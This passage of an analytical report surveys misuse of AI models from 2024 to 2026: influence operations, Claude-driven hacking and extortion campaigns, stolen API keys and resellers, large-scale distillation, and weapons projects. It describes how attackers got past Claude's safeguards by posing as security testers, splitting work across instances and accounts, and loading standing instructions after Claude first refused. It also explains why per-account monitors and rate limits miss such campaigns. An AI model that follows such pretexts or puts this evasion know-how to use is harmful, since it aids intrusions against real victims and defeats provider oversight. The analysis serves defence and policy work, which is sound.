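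The Iranian articles are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's view. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for this group because it produced English that real outlets were willing to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled to do that a few years earlier. Russia could already hire fluent writers, so the model saved it time and money, but for a small company in Tehran the model may determine whether its articles are published at all. Whether AI adds a capability therefore depends on what the user could do before, and OpenAI's conclusion fits well-funded governments better than it fits smaller groups.

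AI may also be able to take over more than the writing. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a commercial influence service that used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Human operators have long done this work, but if a model can both run the accounts and write for them, the number of staff limits the size of an operation less.

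A more basic problem is that OpenAI can draw conclusions only from the operations it has caught, and many of these were careless. Dark Clark's members told an American company's chatbot about their hoaxes and their payroll. Linvill said that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". Some users in one scam from the February 2026 report gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A disciplined group that used a downloaded model and edited its text would not appear in these reports, and the Chinese user's account suggests that some teams already work with such models. Groups that depend heavily on AI have more reason to choose a model that won't refuse their requests or get them reported, so OpenAI's cases may well understate what AI can contribute.

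AI can also remove the mistakes that help investigators. The Burke Institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, in an article that OpenAI's models had not written. When the same group used ChatGPT for its comments, it told the model to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. If models do this well, outsiders will recognise fewer such operations, and clumsy ones will make up a larger share of the known cases.

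Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and an elaborate operation makes a better report than a dull one. The published cases may therefore have reached further than most. OpenAI also benefits if readers believe that its models give propagandists little help, and it has a stake in the American debates about AI that were the subject of its June 2026 report. Outsiders can still check much of its evidence, because the posts and articles it cites were public.

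Ratings have risen since the series began, from Category 2 or below for all five operations reported in May 2024 to Categories 4 and 5 for the two reported in October 2026. This doesn't show that better models made propaganda more effective. The later operations focused on real news outlets, which raises a rating, and OpenAI has found that such operations tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. OpenAI mostly did not see Dark Clark's operators use its models to write campaign material. The Iranian group did use ChatGPT for its articles and its emails to editors, and this use seems to be where AI helped most with the distribution problem Nimmo described in 2024.

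## Cyber operations run with Claude, 2025 to 2026

The propagandists in OpenAI's threat reports mostly had a model write text and then published it themselves. Hackers at first used models in much the same way. A chatbot could explain a security weakness or write a program, but a person had to run the program. Coding agents can run the programs they write. With Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Claude can write a command, run it on a computer, read the result and decide what to try next. Hackers can use this to explore a stranger's network, just as programmers can use it to fix a bug.

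Anthropic also gets more evidence when a hacker uses Claude as an agent. The result of each command goes back to the model, so Anthropic may receive passwords and files from the victim's computers along with the hacker's instructions. In the best-documented cases, though, Claude helped hackers break into systems before Anthropic banned their accounts.

### The extortion campaign reported in August 2025

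Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for those it has observed misusing AI.)

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins and wrote malware designed to avoid detection. It then went through the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited figures from those records. The demands were generally between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic mentions occasional higher ones but does not say whether anybody paid.

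The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic does not disclose how long the campaign lasted or what led to its discovery. The company later dated the discovery to June 2025.

The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. This claim is hard to check, because companies hire testers to break into their networks, and a tester's commands look much like a thief's. The later requests should have been much easier to recognise as criminal, because they involved a ransom note, which a tester doesn't need, but by then the criminal already had the data. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers did not cover it well.

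According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Any of these could have exposed GTG-2002. Anthropic is more specific about another case in the August report, in which North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. It found them after others had reported publicly on the scheme, and private exchanges with partners led it to more accounts.

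### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation in which people made only the main decisions. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

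A person chose the target. The group's software divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once a person had approved the next step, Claude broke in, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by its value as intelligence. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

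Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the blog post accompanying the report, Anthropic says that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which slowed the group down.

To get past Claude's training, the operators said they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They gave each instance of Claude a job that looked legitimate by itself, without the wider plan. They also spread the work over many accounts and hid where their traffic came from.

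This is the only one of Anthropic's main cyber cases with a reasonably clear timeline. Most of it comes from written testimony that Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. An automated system triggered a human investigation, and staff banned accounts over the next ten days as they found them. The last accounts may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks after the attacks began. Graham said the company's systems include classifiers and rules that search for known patterns, but he did not say which of them flagged the activity. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

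The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but did not end its access to networks it had already broken into. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed this access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic notified affected organisations, which then had to remove the intruders themselves.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that some independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because it included no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that outsiders could look for in their own systems. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared such traces privately with partners, including other AI companies. That may have helped those partners protect themselves, but nobody else could check the account. Anthropic corrected its blog post a day after publication. The post had claimed "thousands of requests per second",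 but Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

Some commentators still repeat the wrong figure, including Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee argues that the opening stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams could not see them. This is true of writing the attack code but less convincing for reconnaissance, since Claude scanned the targets' own networks and their security teams could have noticed the scans. Lee is right, however, that only Anthropic could see what connected the separate attacks.

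### The break-ins in Mexico, found by an outside firm

A few months later, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found a campaign run with Claude before Anthropic had publicly mentioned it. The company was testing new ways to track hackers when it came across publicly accessible material from an attack on the Mexican government, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

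Claude objected at first. The hacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding security flaws, but also told Claude to delete the records of its activity. Claude answered that "instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", since honest researchers document what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude detailed written instructions, and Claude mostly complied. Claude Code loaded these instructions in later sessions, so the hacker did not have to persuade it again.

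Data that researchers recovered from the hacker's servers show that Claude ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt, according to Check Point Research. The operation affected nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a period of about seven weeks. The first news reports described about a month of activity, however, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) gives two and a half months.

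Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It did not say whether its own systems had flagged the accounts earlier. Claude's refusals should have been a lead, because they identified an account whose user wanted to attack government networks and hide the evidence. Either nobody followed up on the refusals in time, or Anthropic had other information that it chose not to share.

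OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. It said its models had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. But Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks and on the chances of detection. Check Point Research says the hacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and then gave the results to Claude. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model that refuses to attack a server may still summarise a file from it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had the whole operation in its logs, a problem that also arose with the Russian user who divided work between ChatGPT and Gemini.

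Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the same day, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. But the bans by Anthropic and OpenAI support the central claim that the hacker used their models, and the recovered records are better public evidence than Anthropic had provided for GTG-1002. The records also make Anthropic's earlier report more credible, because they document a similar way of working from the attacker's side.

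It is unclear whether the February bans ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The attackers' servers remained active into June, and their other targets included federal ministries and water utilities. The attackers ran their own copy of a chat program that can connect to many models. Unit 42 discusses this activity alongside Gambit's case but does not establish that the same people were responsible for both.

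Check Point Research also describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal system for breaking into websites that had been running since September 2025. Researchers found it through an exposed server and published their findings in April 2026. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and fix the scanner's code and to decide which of more than 900 confirmed break-ins were most valuable. Much of this would have looked like ordinary programming, and the researchers found no sign that the operator had needed to trick Claude into helping.

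Every operation in Check Point Research's survey was discovered through the attacker's carelessness or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. As with influence operations, the known cases probably leave out careful groups that run downloaded models.

### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Anthropic reported two more espionage groups in September 2026. It links one, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used Claude to research targets, send deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected their malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The hackers themselves mainly chose the targets and adjusted these automated processes.

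Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and many of the attacks worked. The group copied emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took the complete design software for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach travelling officials, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their networks to send malware to guests.

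Anthropic does not say when the misuse began, when it banned the group or what exposed the group. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), an investigation of the hotel attacks, dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the attacks on travellers to early May. On July 31, Microsoft described the intrusions as ongoing. It does not name the models the group used. If Claude was one of them from the beginning, the misuse could have lasted up to six months, since Anthropic's report covers activity it had stopped by August. Anthropic may also have banned the group much earlier, in which case the hackers continued without Claude.

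Outsiders published first in this case too. The security company ReliaQuest described part of the hotel campaign on July 23, and Microsoft followed on July 31. Anthropic's report came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the companies were already working together by the end of July. Anthropic's later publication date therefore doesn't show that it was the last to learn of the campaign.

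GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in the city of Changsha, and at least two of its members were undergraduates. The group set up Claude agents to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, even when nobody was at the keyboard. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents examined foreign government networks, and a set of 13 agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule.

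The group targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic describes three successful intrusions, in which the group took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group used Claude for at least the month it spent researching flaws, but Anthropic does not give the full duration or say what led to the group's discovery.

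Anthropic is more open about how it found some of the influence operations in the same report. It says, for example, that a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led it to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic. Similar information about the two espionage groups would help readers judge whether Anthropic's classifiers work. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold it, since a hacker who learns what triggered an investigation can avoid it next time.

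Google has reported comparable misuse of its Gemini models. Government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini at every stage of an attack, from gaining access to controlling hacked machines, according to *Same AI, Different Mission*, a security podcast episode that summarises Google's findings for the last quarter of 2025. This matches the range of tasks in Anthropic's cases, but the groups may only have asked Gemini for advice at each stage, rather than using it to carry out the attacks.

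Google also found malware that has an AI model write new code for it while it runs. GTG-20006 used AI to rebuild its malware between attacks, whereas this kind can change during one. Providers could have difficulty recognising it, since a request may contain only a small programming task and no conversation that reveals its purpose.

### How long hackers had before a ban

The known times vary widely, but some measure how long a campaign lasted and others how long Anthropic took to notice it. Anthropic needed up to two weeks to detect GTG-1002 and another ten days to remove its accounts. The campaign in Mexico probably lasted about seven weeks. In other cases from the September report, a hacktivist worked for a month with stolen credentials, and criminals used one victim's credentials for roughly three weeks.

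The break-ins were much faster. Anthropic describes a criminal group that went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Lee points out that two weeks was a fairly quick response to GTG-1002, but the group still had continuous access to a fast-working model during that time. Banning accounts after an investigation can therefore protect later victims, but protecting the first ones requires blocking the request before Claude acts on it.

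Anthropic has since added such controls to its most capable models. Classifiers block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and professional security testers can apply for an exemption through a verification programme. By September 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for only about three months, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

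### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, examines 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives a broader view than individual cases, which cannot show what is typical, especially when a company picks the most striking ones. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts. The sample leaves out some banned accounts because the researchers chose only those with enough detail about what the user had done.

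The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under broader tactics, such as gaining access to accounts. They recorded 13,873 observations in all, and the median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but not yet attacked anybody still gets a substantial score, which makes sense for a provider that wants to intervene early. The score measures how concerning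 a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute much of the increase to hackers asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge better detection may also have contributed.

This caveat matters a lot because of when Anthropic improved its detection. It began building a classifier for GTG-2002's methods in the summer of 2025 and improved its cyber classifiers again after finding GTG-1002 that September. Both changes came around the middle of the study and should have made Anthropic better at finding the sort of user who scores highly. Some of the rise could therefore come from users Anthropic would have missed a few months earlier. More capable models and bolder hackers probably contributed too,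 as the individual cases suggest, but the study cannot separate these causes.

Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, which means skill was associated with only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The choice of chat interface, API or Claude Code also made no significant difference, though 80% of the users in the study had misused Claude Code.

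The best marker of the most dangerous users was lateral movement, or getting from one hacked computer to others in the same network. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help with this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Malware development was a poor marker because 560 users had Claude help with it.

The way the score is calculated may explain part of this result. A model that helps someone move through a victim's network (lateral movement) is contributing directly to an attack on a real victim, and both the direct contribution and the real victim raise the score. The researchers removed skill from the score before testing how well skill predicted it, but they describe no similar adjustment for lateral movement. An independent measure, such as the number of organisations each user harmed, would be a better test. Still, a person already inside a hospital's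 network plausibly needs attention sooner than one writing malware at home.

### Why counting bad requests is not enough

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many, and several low-risk users had used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of how it connected its techniques, with Claude carrying out one step after another and choosing what to do next.

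A monitor that ranks accounts by the number of bad requests could therefore get the order badly wrong. Suppose one person asks Claude 40 times to hide a crude piece of malware from antivirus software, and a classifier flags 30 of the requests. Meanwhile, an espionage group divides a real break-in into 40 steps and spreads them over eight accounts. Each step resembles routine security testing, so the classifier flags only two. The first person tops the list, while the group's accounts have at most two flags each and may never reach an investigator.

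Counting different kinds of bad request would not help much either. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the study, while the share of users with at least medium risk rose by more than 20 percentage points.

A better monitor has to consider the wider activity a request belongs to. It would check whether Claude is working in a live network, what Claude did there earlier, and whether other accounts are attacking the same target or using the same tools. It could also use traffic patterns. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect several of these patterns, including long chains of actions that Claude carries out on its own.

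Honest security testers produce many of the same patterns, because they also use agents to explore live networks and move between computers. Distinguishing them from attackers requires knowing whether the network's owner has agreed to the testing, and Claude's users have repeatedly lied about that. Autonomy is also an imperfect signal because, according to Anthropic, a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the September report.

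## Stolen keys, resellers and networks of false accounts

GTG-1002 spread its attack over many accounts, so each held only part of the evidence. Other hackers have used other people's accounts. Both methods weaken most of a provider's controls, because vetting, usage limits, flag counts and bans all apply to accounts. If a thief uses a bank's API key, the provider has vetted the bank, has set limits to suit its business, and would cut the bank off by closing the account. If a company runs 5,000 false accounts, each collects few flags, and closing one barely affects the company. Classifiers still work in both cases, but only on requests that look forbidden on their own.

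### Attacks run on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks, media outlets and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which calls this person GTG-50029, says the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and also built a dark-web search service where visitors could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name.

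The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys that their owners had accidentally left in software anyone could download. The hacktivist switched between keys, so the malicious requests arrived mixed with the owners' own. If a company normally sends 20,000 requests a day, 300 more from a thief look like ordinary variation. Anthropic does not explain how it eventually told the malicious requests from the legitimate ones.

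Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took AI keys from companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The attacks used the key owner's computing power and appeared under the owner's name. Exposed keys are easy to find. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

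A third group, GTG-50020, targeted the AI industry. These Russian-speaking criminals had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms. They tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, which gave access to several providers' models. They used that access to continue attacking the vendor and others. In a follow-up campaign, they attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days.

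The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that the group never got into Anthropic's own. A stolen key gives access only to what its owner is allowed to use, so a provider can limit the damage by giving few customers access to its most dangerous models. Those few customers then become more attractive targets, and Anthropic has seen other groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes.

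### Microsoft takes the thieves to court

Microsoft had the same problem with Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. In late July 2024, it discovered that somebody was using stolen customer keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December.

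The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, altered the service to get around its safety measures and resold access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the group also gave buyers detailed instructions for making sexual images, often of celebrities. The buyers never had an account with Microsoft, so Microsoft could not have vetted or banned them.

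The court issued a temporary restraining order and let Microsoft seize a web domain connected to the operation. Microsoft also got a repository of the group's code taken offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. In 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, whom Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* places in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

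Legal action can take away the website and software that a reseller needs, whichever keys it holds, while replacing a stolen key only makes the thief find another. But Microsoft sued about five months after discovering the abuse, and a court order in one country may have little effect on a defendant in another. The trade also extended beyond one provider. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one defendant had a version of the software for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

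### The trade in access

The reseller relays described earlier need a steady supply of accounts, which they get with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so people there who want it often go through a relay, and so did some of the biologists whose work Anthropic investigated.

People who buy resold access can also be victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. So a provider can't assume that a genuine customer whose account turns up in a relay put it there.

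Some resellers also record their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them for training. A company that gets Claude's answers this way does not need its own account, so there is no account to ban. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running a relay through a shell company. The relay offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that it was meant to collect training data.

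### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone secretly uses it on a large scale to copy another company's model without permission, usually through fraudulent accounts.

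In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months.

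Alibaba's operators had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, also collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean up the text for training its GLM models.

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of these exchanges as training material. As a result, an engineer who thought they were using Kimi to build a system for a large state-owned enterprise exposed several Chinese companies' internal code and working passwords to Anthropic. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded selected customers' requests in the same way.

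### What a limit on each account could catch

OpenAI had already used rate limits for GPT-3, but whether they help against traffic on this scale depends on how many requests each account sends. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's relay carried almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests per account per day.

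The table also includes Xiaomi, which Anthropic says used Claude to rework its own users' conversations into training data. The first row comes from an Anthropic letter that Reuters reported on in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The other rows use figures from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
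|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |

A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have affected only Alibaba, at its peak. A limit of 200 would also have affected Zhipu, but it could be a nuisance for honest programmers. The hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies had Claude run about 156 commands per session, so an honest programmer running a coding agent for two long sessions a day could easily reach Zhipu's average. Anthropic would have had to stop every customer after five requests to affect Moonshot's relay.

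Even the busier campaigns could have adapted. With a limit of 200, Zhipu would have needed 386 accounts instead of 273 to send the same traffic. Alibaba could have lowered its average to about 600 exchanges per account by dividing the 3 million exchanges equally among the nearly 5,000 accounts in its first group. A limit therefore catches only operators who have too few accounts or don't take care to spread traffic across them.

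These averages could hide large differences between accounts. Zhipu rotated through its 273 accounts, so some may have been very busy for a day and then idle. The Zhipu figure also counts only the exchanges that went through its system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If the same accounts handled all of them, the average was about 1,100 a day per account, more than Alibaba's.

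Moonshot's figure covers only the customer requests it forwarded. Its total of 23 million exchanges in three months comes to about 250,000 a day. Even if those 5,380 accounts had sent all of them, each would have averaged about 46 a day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses Claude at work.

### What happened after the bans

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic found that some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competing companies were using the same resellers. Closing accounts used by one company may therefore inconvenience several others, but a reseller with that many customers has good reason to replace the closed accounts.

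The ban does not seem to have reduced Alibaba's use of Claude for long. In its letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to June 5, or about 640,000 a day. It later reported 151 million for May to July. Even if that total includes all of the earlier 28.8 million, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic may have recognised only part of the traffic by June. In that case, the increase is smaller than it looks, but the first investigation missed a great deal.

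The companies that Anthropic had accused in February did not stop either. Neither public exposure nor earlier enforcement kept out DeepSeek, which went from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. The two figures don't measure the same activity, because by July DeepSeek was also using Claude to answer customers.

Anthropic had more success with Claude Fable's cyber safeguards, which did not depend on accounts. Zhipu tried to copy the model's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its attempts. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Most of the unwanted traffic went to the other company.

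### Signals that connect accounts

Monitoring can detect a group of coordinated accounts even when each one looks normal. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be very unlikely to switch together in this way.

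Repetition is another clue that somebody is collecting training data. Thousands of honest people might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, but tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of accounts, all focused on the same narrow skill, are suspicious. Repetition would have been less useful for detecting Moonshot's relay, because its requests came from real customers with different tasks.

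Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. In Moonshot's case, banning one of the 5,380 accounts would have cut the relay's traffic by only about six requests a day out of 30,000. Anthropic would have had to close about 2,700 accounts at once to halve the traffic.

Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects that they are reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country. This makes false accounts harder to set up, though GTG-50020 had already got past similar checks at other companies. Verification does little about stolen keys, since the rightful owner would pass the check and the thief could keep using the account. A better sign of theft is a sudden change in how a customer uses the model, such as when a bakery's ordering assistant starts examining government networks.

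In an advisory of September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended a more covert response, in which providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. The objection is strong, because a customer who is wrongly banned can at least complain and so alert the provider to its mistake.

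### Whether distillation is a safety problem

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry made outside office hours, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

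The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. In a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce said that neither evidence nor law supported American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, apparently to suggest that there was no time to copy them. MiniMax's switch within a day weakens that argument. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in September the ministry called the agencies' advisory groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

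Some independent researchers also doubted the case against Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they saw no evidence of distillation and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic published much more detail two months later, and the agencies' advisory supports its general account. Outsiders still cannot check the request logs, and evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers does not show how much those answers improved Kimi.

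A more basic objection is that Anthropic is presenting a commercial grievance as a safety matter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calling the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is hardly neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, but Anthropic does have a lot of money at stake. In June, Fortune (2026) linked the dispute to Anthropic's plans to go public and the question of whether it could defend its lead. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company uses distillation itself. He also made a commercial argument against unauthorised distillation, that it lets competitors shorten their research and charge less.

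Anthropic argues that copying is a safety risk because a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Its own experiments suggest that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Foreign governments could use such models for surveillance or cyberattacks, and so could anyone else if a developer published the weights.

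This is plausible, but a model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer trained it from scratch. Distillation adds to the danger to the extent that it gives developers powerful models sooner, and Anthropic has not published figures on how much sooner. The commercial and safety arguments can both be right, and either would give Anthropic reason to stop the copying.

The relays also create a more immediate safety problem. According to Anthropic, one of the Kimi users whose requests reached Claude was probably connected with the Chinese military. This user uploaded records from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person they tracked was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could close the accounts Moonshot used to forward the request, but the user was Moonshot's customer and could keep asking Kimi.

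## Weapons and biological research found on Claude, 2025 to 2026

People with military connections also reached Claude by routes other than Moonshot's relay. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes six groups that used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons or to gather information and supplies for weapons programmes. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The report also covers five biological research projects that could have helped somebody make a weapon.

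### A guided rocket in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of other missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but according to Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context points to the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

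The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing guidance and control software, another doing research, and a third checking the first one's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell's members concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

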